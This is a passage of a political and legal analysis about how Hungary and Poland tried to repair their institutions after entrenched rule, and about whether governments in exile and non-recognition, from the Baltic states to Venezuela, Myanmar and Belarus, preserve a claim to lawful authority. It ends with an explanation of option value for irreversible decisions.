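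A new government with 52% of the seats could not have changed laws that required a two-thirds majority. A Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could have vetoed its budget, and the president could have dissolved parliament if it had no budget by the end of March. Fidesz's opponents could therefore have won an election and still been unable to govern for long.

Hungary's electoral law helps the largest party turn a modest lead into a two-thirds majority. Voters choose 106 of the 199 members in single-seat districts and the other 93 from party lists. Votes for losing candidates count again for their party's list, and so do votes that the winner did not need. If a candidate wins a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, her party's list gets another 9,999 votes and her rival's gets 20,000. Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with 45% of the vote.

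Fidesz tightened its control of the media more gradually. It ran the public broadcaster from the start, and in 2018 owners friendly to the party gave more than 400 private outlets to a single foundation. Independent journalists kept working, mostly online, which later gave Orbán's challenger a way to reach voters.

### What the EU tried and where it stalled

Only Article 7 of the EU treaty can take away a government's vote in EU decisions. The first step is a warning, which requires four fifths of the governments to find a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values. Sanctions require the leaders of all the other member states to agree that the breach is serious and persistent. On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament asked the governments to warn Hungary, a request it still cites (European Parliament, 2025). The governments held hearings but never voted on the request.

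Sanctions were unrealistic because any one ally could block them. The Commission had started the same procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Hungarian and Polish governments promised to protect each other. After Poland's government changed in 2023, the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not let the EU take away Hungary's vote. The governments never issued the warning either, although two or three allies could not have stopped it. They were probably reluctant to condemn a colleague whose vote they needed on other matters.

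The Commission can bring infringement cases without the member governments' agreement. It sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, and if the government still refuses to comply, the Commission sues it in the Court of Justice. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission has to go back to the court to ask for fines.

Such cases usually take years, and each covers only one breach. Hungary's lower retirement age forced out more than 200 judges in 2012. The court handled the case unusually quickly and ruled in November that the change was age discrimination, but by then other people held many of the senior posts. Some of the dismissed judges took compensation instead of returning. Baka won a case at the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to a separate organisation, the Council of Europe, but he did not get his post back.

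The Court of Justice did better in Poland in 2018, when the government lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges. Within months the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case was pending, and the judges went back to work. The government had not yet replaced them, so there was much less to undo.

Suspending money requires fewer votes than Article 7. Under the 2020 conditionality regulation, the Commission can propose withholding funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget, and a qualified majority of governments decides. That means 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, so Hungary and Poland could not block a suspension by themselves. They instead delayed the regulation by threatening to veto the EU's budget, which needs unanimity. To end the standoff, EU leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for the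 Court of Justice to confirm that the regulation was legal, which it did in February 2022. The Commission began the procedure against Hungary that April, just after Orbán had won another election, and the governments suspended the €6.3 billion in December.

The Commission also withheld larger sums under the ordinary rules for regional aid and the post-pandemic recovery fund. It could release the regional aid without member governments' approval, which left it open to pressure. In December 2023 it unblocked about €10 billion of that aid, saying Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence. The next day Orbán left the room so that other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Critics thought the EU had bought his cooperation.

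Money suspended under the regulation expires if the government hasn't met the conditions within two years after the year for which the money was budgeted. Hungary lost a billion this way at the end of 2024 and a similar sum a year later, each roughly half a percent of its annual economic output. Orbán evidently preferred those losses to meeting the EU's remaining conditions.

### Why Orbán still lost

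Péter Magyar belonged to Fidesz's circle until February 2024, when a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case led him to break with the party. Fidesz had spent years portraying its opponents as left-wing or foreign-backed, which was harder to do with a conservative former insider. Magyar toured small towns that earlier opposition leaders had neglected, and several smaller parties stood aside for his party, Tisza.

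Living standards also counted against the government. Inflation exceeded 25% in early 2023, and the economy hardly grew for several years after. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, describes public spending and health care as in dire straits when Orbán left. Frozen EU funds, high energy prices and weak demand in Germany all made this worse, and it is hard to say how many votes Orbán lost because of the frozen funds.

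The electoral law that Fidesz had written ended up helping its opponent, Tisza. According to Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, Tisza won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats, while Fidesz won 38% of the vote and 26% of the seats. Four years earlier, Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with the same 54% of the vote. Turnout rose from 69.6% to 79%.

If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107, enough to form a government but 26 short of the 133 needed to change the constitution. Magyar would then have faced the cardinal laws, the Budget Council and a president chosen by Fidesz, and could not have bypassed them. A ruler who designs an electoral system to exaggerate his own victories risks giving the same advantage to an opponent whose party becomes the largest.

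### The removal of President Sulyok

Magyar asked the heads of the main constitutional bodies to resign by the end of May 2026. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's members of parliament had elected in 2024, refused. On 29 May he asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to assess the demands for his departure. He also asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether a constitutional amendment could end an official's term. Seven of its judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court never ruled.

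On 22 June the government published a draft seventeenth amendment to the constitution and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the vote. *Hungary's president signs amendment ending his term* (Qazinform) reports that President Sulyok signed it because a president cannot ask the Constitutional Court to review an amendment's content, and because he believed refusing would breach his duties. His term ended on 20 July, four weeks after the draft appeared.

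The amendment restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president, Orbán ally Péter Polt. It also took away some of the majority's advantages. The judges can now elect their own president and review tax and budget laws again, and other judges have more say in who leads the ordinary courts. Parliament reduced the number of subjects that need a two-thirds majority and abolished the Budget Council's veto, so future governments will be able to do more with an ordinary majority.

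Other provisions were harder to explain as repairs. Anyone who has served twelve years in parliament, including years served before the rule took effect, can no longer stand for election. Tisza is a new party, so the rule mainly affects its opponents. Gizińska reports that it will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election. A June amendment had already limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post.

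In August parliament elected Baka president, fifteen years after Fidesz voted to remove him from the Supreme Court. In his first speech, he said that Hungarians could not build a new country on revenge (The Standard, *Hungary parliament elects former supreme court head Andras Baka as president*). Fidesz boycotted this vote too, because it does not accept that Sulyok's term has ended.

### Restoring the rule of law by contested means

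The argument for removing entrenched appointees is that they can delay or block a new government's reforms for years. *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, published on the IACL-AIDC Blog, illustrates this risk with Poland. Respecting every fixed term would let a defeated ruler keep much of his influence through people he chose without the opposition's input.

Nóra Chronowski adds in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) that Sulyok had forfeited his claim to be a neutral guardian of the constitution. In 2025 he signed, without objection, an amendment that let ministers suspend some dual nationals' citizenship and helped the government ban Budapest Pride. He turned to the Constitutional Court only when his own post was at risk. Ordinary impeachment was an unpromising alternative, because it requires proof of an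 intentional breach and the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have decided the case.

Chronowski also argues that parliament did not target Sulyok personally, because it could have nominated him again. This is unconvincing because the same majority had spent months trying to remove him. She points out that Fidesz had used similar constitutional provisions to end the terms of Baka and the data protection commissioner, but European courts ruled against both removals.

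Human Rights Watch criticised the plan in June for lacking due process. Sulyok called the amendment a damaging precedent, and Balázs Hidvéghi of Fidesz, in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), called the removals political revenge. Hidvéghi argues that parliament could have used the existing procedure if Sulyok had broken the law, and that it wrote a special rule because he had not. He says parliament also removed a fifth constitutional judge, Csaba Hende, because Hende had spent twelve years in parliament.

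Some of the most useful criticism comes from people who wanted Sulyok to go. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, they argue that his record could justify his removal, but that the government should have explained the decision in detail and compared it with the alternatives. Instead, the government put it in a brief final provision and referred vaguely to an extraordinary mandate from voters. The three lawyers accept the Venice Commission's view that fixed terms may be cut short if the intervention is clearly justified, proportionate and widely discussed beforehand, and if successors are chosen through independent procedures.

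Fazekas and colleagues also think the amendment removed too few constitutional judges. It used an age limit, which removes a judge of 70 but not one of 60, whatever their records. They would have ended the terms of all judges whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition participation, and given today's opposition a real say in choosing the replacements. This would have been more disruptive, but it would have addressed what was wrong with the appointments.

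The government chose a slower method for the president of Hungary's highest court, letting judges start his removal. Its politicians have suggested that parliament could dismiss him if two thirds of the judges who vote support it. If only 60% did, he would stay in office even though most of the voting judges had no confidence in him. Fazekas and colleagues would have preferred a one-off amendment that ended his term once parliament had elected a successor. They therefore object mainly to the procedure for Sulyok's removal, not to using an amendment for one person.

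Removing a partisan president can make it easier for others to constrain the government, if the successor is independent. But the ban on long-serving members of parliament keeps 22 opposition politicians out of the next election, which makes it harder for voters to replace the government. The ban also did not help restore the courts or release EU money.

The strongest objection to the whole approach is that whoever wins next could do the same. Under the present electoral law, a party with 54% of the vote has won a two-thirds majority twice in a row, and such a majority can end the term of any official it dislikes. Magyar has promised a new constitution and electoral law by 2030, and he announced the start of the process on 2 December 2026, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. If the next election takes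 place under the present law, the removals will look much more like what Fidesz did in 2010.

### The frozen money and a ruling against Magyar

In May 2026 Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed a plan to release €16.4 billion, around 8% of Hungary's annual output. Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Euronews, breaks this down into around €10 billion of recovery money, €4.2 billion that the Commission agreed in September to release, and €2.2 billion that stayed frozen over academic freedom and the rights of LGBTI+ people. Hungary's parliament changed more than 100 laws to meet the conditions.

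Hungary requested the recovery money on 30 September, the last possible day. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions. The exception was a report on how well Hungary's tax rules work (The Brussels Times, *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*). Other governments still had to give their opinion, and officials expected to pay by the end of the year.

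The deadline gave Magyar's government a good reason to hurry, although careful constitutional reform needs time for consultation. But the deadline does not excuse the rush over the presidency, because the government could have allowed a longer debate about Sulyok without delaying the laws on procurement or asset declarations.

In December the Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law on state assets that parliament had passed in November and Baka had referred to the court before signing. According to the lawyer Zoltán Lomnici Jr, a critic of the government quoted in Origo's *A kapkodás miatt kaszálta el a vagyonvédelmi törvényt az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), the government had pushed the bill through in about 26 hours. The judges accepted the law's aim of protecting public property, but found that it restricted minority investors' rights even in funds where the state had no majority.

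The ruling is some evidence that Magyar's majority has not simply taken over the institutions. The president, whom Tisza chose, had questioned a Tisza law, and the court had ruled against the government. Magyar's response was less reassuring. Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* quotes him as promising to settle the matter within days and complaining that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere. He can settle it lawfully by correcting the faults the judges found, but he also has the votes to change the constitution instead, as Fidesz did after rulings it disliked.

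The Venice Commission has not yet decided whether the removals met European standards. It sent delegations in July and October and put the Hungarian questions on the agenda for its session of 11–12 December 2026. Its opinions are not binding, and a critical one would probably not return Sulyok to office.

### Poland without the votes

Poland's Law and Justice party never had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. After winning the 2015 election, it instead weakened the courts through ordinary laws and disputed appointments. It put three judges on the Constitutional Tribunal in seats the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. From 2018 it let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges. By the mid-2020s the new council had recommended between 2,500 and 3,000 appointments or promotions, and European courts had ruled that it was not independent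 enough.

Donald Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house of Poland's parliament in October 2023. That was 28 short of the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto with all members present. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked the coalition's main judicial reforms or sent them to a tribunal that his allies controlled. Karol Nawrocki, also backed by Law and Justice, succeeded him in August 2025 for a five-year term.

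Tusk's government therefore used powers that did not require the president's signature. In December 2023 its culture minister dismissed the managers of the public broadcasters under company law, although an earlier statute had given that power to a separate media council. Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, and the minister put them into liquidation. The government said it was ending years of party propaganda, while critics said a minister could not ignore a statute just because he thought it unconstitutional. Because the government lacked the votes to amend the constitution, the dispute was about executive decisions, whose legality is often less clear than that of amendments.

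The judges have been harder to deal with than the broadcasters. Cancelling every appointment made through the disputed council would cast doubt on a huge number of rulings and punish some judges who had done nothing wrong. Reviewing the appointments individually would be fairer, but it would take years and require a law that the president can veto.

A dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal shows how little a parliamentary majority may achieve. In April 2026 four judges elected by parliament took their oath in the parliament building because President Nawrocki refused to receive it. He called the ceremony invalid, and the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, kept the four from hearing cases. According to Eska's *Komisja Wenecka wzywa prezydenta Nawrockiego. Apeluje o przyjęcie ślubowania od sędziów TK*, Nawrocki also refused to swear in Maciej Berek, whom parliament elected in September,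 until he saw proof that Berek was qualified.

The Venice Commission took parliament's side in October. Its opinion, reported in TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, treats the president's part in the oath as ceremonial and recommends another way for judges to take it if he refuses. But the Commission could not make Święczkowski assign cases to the judges. In December 2026 the coalition still lacked the votes to override Nawrocki, whose term runs until 2030, and the status of the judges appointed through the disputed council remained unresolved.

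### Whether EU money or domestic votes mattered more

Poland and Hungary received EU money in nearly opposite circumstances. In February 2024 the Commission gave Poland access to up to €137 billion based on the new government's plans, before the main judicial laws had passed, and it closed the Article 7 procedure three months later. The money did not give Tusk the votes to override a veto. Magyar already had the votes he needed before Hungary received the money, and his government met nearly all of the conditions for the recovery funds in less than five months.

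Orbán had faced many of the same conditions and accepted only some of them. Withholding funds may still have influenced who won elections, since both Law and Justice and Fidesz lost while the EU was doing so. But Hungarians had re-elected Orbán in April 2022, when the Commission was already holding up the country's recovery plan. Three elections are too few to separate the effect of frozen funds from that of inflation, scandals or better opponents.

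Domestic votes mattered more than EU money for removing Orbán, and the size of Magyar's majority mattered more for what followed. EU money mainly affected which laws the new government changed and how quickly. It has much less effect on a government that expects to lose power by complying.

By 2012 Hungary's parliament and president no longer seriously constrained Orbán, and the Constitutional Court became much weaker over the following years. Article 7 was never a realistic way for the EU to stop him. Elections were unfair but stayed open, because opponents could still stand, officials counted the votes and Orbán left when he lost. In the end Hungary was still at the first step of the five-step scale, where ordinary procedure can remove a ruler. Few people could have been confident of that after his fourth consecutive victory in 2022.

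Restoring Hungary's earlier level of democracy will take longer. Nord and Lindberg found that almost no democracy has returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, and Hungary's decline lasted about sixteen. Hungary now has a better chance than most of becoming an exception, but the large majority that makes repair possible also leaves the new government with few domestic constraints.

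## Governments in exile, non-recognition and legal continuity

Hungarians could repair their institutions through their own parliament. Where an occupier or a junta has closed parliament, opponents may only be able to maintain a legal claim from abroad and wait. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did this for about half a century after the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. Such a claim rarely removes a ruler, and mainly affects what can be restored after something else removes him.

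### What a claim can preserve

A government in exile claims to be the lawful government of a country that someone else controls. Non-recognition means other states refuse to accept the new ruler, or an annexation, as lawful. One can exist without the other. The United States received Estonia's diplomats throughout the Cold War but never recognised the government that Estonian exiles formed in Norway in 1953.

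A claim that other states accept can prevent the ruler from taking over embassies and a United Nations seat, keep treaties in force and let citizens abroad renew their passports. It can also settle in advance who should govern next, which leaves rival groups less to fight over when the ruler falls.

Non-recognition can also keep money from a ruler. Venezuela deposited 31 tons of gold at the Bank of England in 2008, and that gold is now worth up to $4 billion, according to *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026). Britain rejected President Nicolás Maduro's 2018 re-election and recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó instead. Two rival boards then claimed to speak for Venezuela's central bank. The London courts had to decide who could give instructions about the gold, not who owned it, as Fakti.bg's *Делси Родригес поиска връщане на златото на Венецуела* (2026)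 explains. British judges follow their government on recognition, under what Fox News' *UK keeps billions in Venezuelan gold reserves frozen at Bank of England* (2026) calls the "One Voice doctrine". The Supreme Court ruled in Guaidó's favour on recognition in 2021, and the gold was still in London in November 2026.

### When control becomes lawful authority

Under the doctrine of effectiveness, lasting control becomes lawful authority. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen set out its best-known version in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), where he argued that a legal order is valid only while people by and large obey it. If revolutionaries win and people start obeying them, lawyers have to treat the new order as valid, but if the revolutionaries lose, the same acts are treason.

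Pakistan's Supreme Court used this reasoning in *State v Dosso*. President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution on 7 October 1958, and twenty days later the court held that the change was lawful because it had succeeded. General Ayub Khan forced Mirza out that same night. Twenty days is too short to show that a country has accepted a new regime, and judges who approve a coup so early help it to succeed.

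The same court overruled *Dosso* in April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab*, and called General Yahya Khan a usurper four months after he had given up power. When General Zia ul-Haq seized power in 1977, the court accepted his coup within months under the doctrine of necessity, which excuses unlawful acts that an emergency demands.

In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council in London, then the highest appeal court for many former colonies, held that Ian Smith's white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia was unlawful because Britain was still trying to regain control and might succeed. Smith had been in control since declaring independence from Britain in 1965. Lord Reid reasoned that if the judges had called Smith the lawful ruler, Britain would have been opposing a lawful ruler by asserting its own rights. On this view, an ousted government that keeps contesting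 power can stop a usurper's control from becoming lawful. Within two months, Rhodesia's own senior judges refused to follow the ruling, and Smith governed until 1979.

| Case | Time since the seizure | Ruling on the regime | Was anyone still contesting power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dosso*, Pakistan, 1958 | 20 days | Lawful | No organised rival |
| *Prasad*, Fiji, 2001 | 9 months | Unlawful | Yes, the elected government |
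| *Madzimbamuto*, Rhodesia, 1968 | 2 years 8 months | Unlawful | Yes, Britain |
| *Asma Jilani*, Pakistan, 1972 | 3 years | Unlawful | The ruler had already fallen |
| *Vallabhaji*, Seychelles, 1981 | 4 years | Lawful | No, according to the court |

In these five cases, whether the regime had a rival predicts the ruling better than how long it had ruled. Courts that consider only who is in control can end up approving each successive regime. Lesotho's judges accepted the regime that soldiers installed in 1986, and then the one that replaced it in 1990.

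### The test that Fiji's judges applied

On 19 May 2000 George Speight's gunmen took Fiji's prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, and members of his cabinet hostage in parliament. Ten days later the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, announced that the 1997 constitution no longer applied. In July he handed power to an unelected civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, whom the judges called an ordinary citizen, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force.

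The judges first considered necessity. A later Fijian case, *Qarase v. Bainimarama* (2008), sets out the conditions they used: an emergency that the constitution does not provide for, no other reasonable course, and no more action than the emergency requires. Bainimarama could have relied on necessity to restore order before returning to the constitution, but not to abolish it.

That left effectiveness. In the Court of Appeal of Fiji's *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), the judges remarked that Kelsen's theories might too readily reward a usurper, and they applied a stricter test:

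- The regime has to prove its case, and to a high civil standard.
- It must be in firm administrative control, with no rival government. A rival does not need an army, and an elected government willing to return to office counts.
- People must be obeying the regime because they accept it, not because they are afraid.
- The longer it has ruled, the more likely it is that people have accepted it.
- Elections are strong evidence of acceptance, and a regime that denies people a vote will find acceptance harder to prove.
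- Judges assess all this as things stand at the hearing.

The regime failed to prove that the public had accepted its rule. A former minister testified that Chaudhry's coalition still had at least 44 of the 71 seats in the lower house. The regime's evidence of public support came almost entirely from officials, while Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of statements against it. Tax and land offices had kept working, but the judges thought this proved little. The regime had banned protest meetings and forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of a return to parliamentary democracy, so it could not treat public silence as consent.

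The regime complied, as its lawyer had promised during the hearing. The Great Council of Chiefs accepted the judgment within two weeks, and Fijians voted under the 1997 constitution that August and September. But Chaudhry did not return to office. The president dissolved parliament before it could meet, and Laisenia Qarase, who had led the unelected government, won the election. When opponents challenged how this had happened, the government argued that the election had made the question moot, according to a 2003 judgment of the Court of Appeal of Fiji.

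Bainimarama overthrew Qarase in December 2006. In April 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled against the new regime, as it had ruled against an earlier one in *Prasad*, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge. The *Prasad* ruling therefore took effect largely because the military had agreed to obey it.

### The Baltic states from 1940 to 1991

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940. On 23 July the acting US secretary of state, Sumner Welles, condemned the takeover in a statement now known as the Welles Declaration. The United States kept refusing to recognise the annexation until the three countries regained their independence. More than fifty countries eventually followed, according to Alo Kuusik, writing for a Baltic American advocacy group. Official American maps did not show the three states as Soviet territory.

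Their legations, which ranked below embassies, stayed open in Washington. The Daily Signal reports that Lithuanian diplomats kept working in an office their country had opened in 1924. The US government had frozen Baltic assets a week before the declaration, and it let the legations draw on them. Sweden, by contrast, handed over the Baltic gold in its care in 1940. In the late 1960s, Britain sold the Baltic gold it was holding to settle claims against the Soviet Union, and it repaid the Baltic states only in the 1990s.

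Non-recognition did not end Soviet rule or soften it much. Soviet authorities deported well over 100,000 people from the three Baltic countries in the 1940s alone. Estonian World's *Eighty years since the US refusal to accept the annexation of Estonia* points out that the United States was unable to confront the Soviet Union there by force. Independence came after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had allowed mass movements to form and the failed coup of August 1991 had crippled the central government. Ukraine and the other Soviet republics became independent in the same year without fifty years of non-recognition, so such a policy was not essential for leaving the Soviet Union.

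A *Joint statement* by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States and the other two Baltic governments credits the declaration with providing a framework for the Baltic states' legal survival and later restoration. This claim is fairer, because the three Baltic governments presented their countries as old states resuming their independence, which made it easier for Western governments to restore relations quickly. Latvia brought back its 1922 constitution. Lithuania's parliament reinstated the 1938 constitution in March 1990 and suspended it the same evening, to show that it was continuing the old state before giving it new rules. Estonia wrote a new constitution, and in 1992 the last head of its exile government handed his credentials to the newly elected president.

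Legal continuity had its harshest effects on citizenship. Estonia and Latvia automatically recognised as citizens only those who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants. About a third of Estonia's residents and nearly 30% of Latvia's therefore had to apply for citizenship. Most of them were Russian speakers who had arrived under Soviet rule or whose parents had. Lithuania, with its smaller Russian minority, offered citizenship to nearly all permanent residents, which shows that legal continuity did not require the stricter rule.

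### France, Spain and Haiti

General Charles de Gaulle had almost no legal claim when he reached London in June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, later based at Vichy, had come to power through French institutions, and the United States kept an ambassador there until 1942. De Gaulle gained colonies in Africa, then an army and an administration in Algiers. After the Normandy landings in 1944, his officials took over liberated towns before the Americans could set up a military government. His provisional government declared that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist and annulled Vichy's constitutional acts, but kept many of its ordinary laws for the time being. Lord Pearce took a similar view in the Rhodesian case, accepting acts needed for the orderly running of a state if they did not help the usurper or violate citizens' constitutional rights. Without such a rule, restoring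 a government could cast doubt on the validity of every marriage and land sale since its fall.

The Spanish Republic's exiles had a better legal claim than de Gaulle, but it never returned them to power. They had lost the civil war in 1939, their leaders quarrelled over money and strategy, and they had already spent most of the gold reserve. In 1946 the UN recommended that members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid, but it dropped the recommendation in 1950, when Western governments wanted Francisco Franco's help in the Cold War. Mexico recognised the exiles until 1977. The king Franco had chosen and officials of the old regime negotiated the transition to democracy with opposition parties inside Spain. The exile government dissolved itself days after the 1977 election.

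A military coup overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. The United States continued to recognise him and gave him access to frozen Haitian funds. About 20,000 American troops restored him to office in October 1994, after three years of sanctions had failed to do so. He had roughly sixteen months of his term left, and it was not extended to make up for the time he had lost.

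### Venezuela, Myanmar and Belarus in 2026

Guaidó claimed Venezuela's presidency in January 2019 as head of the National Assembly elected in 2015, and more than fifty countries recognised him. He never controlled the army or the ministries. Opposition legislators abolished his interim government at the end of 2022 but kept the 2015 Assembly, although its five-year term had already ended.

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In March the US State Department told a New York court that it recognised her government, according to the pro-government Orinoco Tribune's *Acting President Delcy Rodríguez* (2026). In June the American embassy still called the 2015 Assembly the last democratic institution that Washington recognised (Runrun.es, *John Barrett se reúne con Dinorah Figuera*, 2026). The Assembly's president, Dinorah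 Figuera, had just returned from eight years in exile. She now leads the opposition side in talks with Rodríguez's government. The Assembly's old claim has won its members a place in these talks, but not control of the government. In November the two sides agreed to revise the law against hatred and seek the return of the gold together, and endorsed the process for choosing a new supreme court (2001online, *Gobierno y AN-2015 cierran cuarta ronda de diálogo*).

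The United States has also gained leverage over Venezuela. The country's income from oil and minerals goes into an account in American custody, and its central bank must request and justify each release, according to Infobae's *La oposición venezolana llevará al diálogo con el chavismo el reclamo* (2026). An outside power that frees a country from a ruler may have little interest in restoring the people it used to recognise as the government.

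Opponents of Myanmar's 2021 coup formed a National Unity Government, which works with armed groups that hold parts of the country. Kyaw Moe Tun, the elected government's ambassador to the UN, refused to serve the junta and has kept his seat. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, has been a civilian president since April 2026, and in September his government declared the envoy illegitimate (AFP's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026)). On 2 December the UN again left Kyaw Moe Tun in place by deferring its choice between the rival claims. The deferral does not recognise the National Unity Government, and it did not stop the bombing. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) counts at least 100 deaths from military air strikes in the preceding two weeks.

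Most Western governments reject Alexander Lukashenko's claimed victory over Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya in Belarus's 2020 election, but his diplomats still run the country's embassies and occupy its UN seat. Lithuania housed and guarded Tsikhanouskaya at a cost of about €1 million a year. When it reduced her protection in October 2025, her Vilnius office closed for a week, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Reduced protection, rising tensions* (2025). She has worked mainly from Warsaw since February 2026, and in November she opened an office there that she wants to make the seat of a government in exile (TASR's *Cichanovská otvorila vo Varšave nové priestory bieloruskej opozície* (2026)). The United States has been lifting sanctions in return for the release of political prisoners. In tv3.lt's *Cichanouskaja apie JAV ir Rusijos susitarimą*, Tsikhanouskaya supports the releases but worries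 that the contacts could turn into political acceptance of Lukashenko.

### Why some claims were used and others lapsed

| Claim | Outside support | Assets or territory | Unity | Change in the ruling power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic states | Steady for 51 years | Legations and some frozen funds | Exiles divided, but the claim belonged to the state | Soviet collapse | Used |
| Free France | British, later American | Colonies and an army | Mostly united by 1943 | German defeat | Used |
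| Aristide | American, with troops | Frozen funds | One elected president | US intervention | Used |
| Spanish Republic | Faded after 1950 | Almost none | Poor | Franco's death | Lapsed |
| Venezuela's 2015 Assembly | Strong, then shared with its rival | Companies and gold abroad | Poor | Maduro's capture | Partly used |
| Myanmar | Partial | UN seat, some territory | Loose alliance | None yet | Open |
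| Belarus | Limited | Donated offices | Moderate | None yet | Open |

All three successful claims needed a change in the ruling power, which the exiles did not bring about alone. Such a change is not enough by itself. Franco died and American forces captured Maduro, but in both countries insiders from the old regime stayed in charge and other governments were willing to deal with them. Assets help exiles last, but the Baltic legations managed with very little. Seven cases are too few to rank these conditions, and counting forgotten exile governments would probably make the method look less effective.

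A claim also lasts longer if it belongs to a state rather than to particular politicians. Elected terms expire and exiled ministers die, so a government's mandate weakens over time, as the 2015 Assembly's has. Estonia's claim in 1991 belonged to the state, so it didn't depend on arguing that the ministers of 1940 should still be governing.

Durability matters because the opportunity to use a claim may come at any time. If an occupying power had a 2% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), a claim that lasted 51 years would have a 64% chance of still being maintained when the collapse came. A claim that lasted four years, as Guaidó's did, would have about an 8% chance.

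### Estonia's data embassy

A restored government needs to know who its citizens are and who owned what. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, including the population, land and business registers, in a data centre there. Estonia owns and controls the servers, and the agreement gives them protection like that of an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials cannot access or search them without permission. If an invader seized the computers in Tallinn, Estonian officials abroad could still prove who held citizenship or land and keep some public services running.

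The copies are useful only if they are recent and someone outside the country has the technical keys and legal authority to use them. They would not stop an occupier from using the original registers to find people. They would also do little against an Estonian leader who seized power from within, because Luxembourg's agreement is with the Estonian state, which he would claim to represent.

### What the method needs from the outside world

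Legal continuity depends on governments that the ruler cannot control and that will host his opponents for decades, even when dealing with him would be more profitable. It also depends on foreign banks and courts following those governments' decisions. It therefore works better against the ruler of a small country with money abroad than against the ruler of a great power. If someone seized power in the United States or China, most governments would need to trade and negotiate with the new ruler, and few could refuse him recognition for long.

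These claims also depended on the ruling power eventually changing. If AI let a regime outlast its leader, exiles might never get an opening like those of 1944 or 1991. They could still keep accurate records and a lawful claim as long as some independent country protected them. If one ruler dominated every country, no foreign government could host them or refuse to hand over their assets.

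## The value of keeping options open when an outcome may be permanent

A country that still governs itself can refuse to take a step that it could not reverse. If the step would have turned out well, refusing means losing its benefits. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and roads worked out how to compare this loss with the option value of refusing, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

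### Why averages favour the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a government deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging next year, but it can't undo the logging if people later discover that the forest was worth more than the timber. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion while studying a ring road planned through public forests around Paris.

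Both papers found that planners go wrong when they replace an uncertain future benefit with its average. Suppose a forest's timber is worth 10, and the forest left standing will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The standing forest's average value is 9, so a planner who compares averages will cut it down and get 10. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value will cut it down only if it turns out to be worthless, and so will get either 10 or 18, an average of 14.

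In general, if *D* is the value of developing and *P* the value of preserving, then

E[max(*D*, *P*)] ≥ max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where E means the expected, or average, value. The left side can't be smaller, because it allows the best choice in each case instead of one choice for all cases. The gap between the two sides (4 in the example) is the option value. It does not depend on disliking risk, so even someone happy to take any fair bet should wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, used averages anyway.

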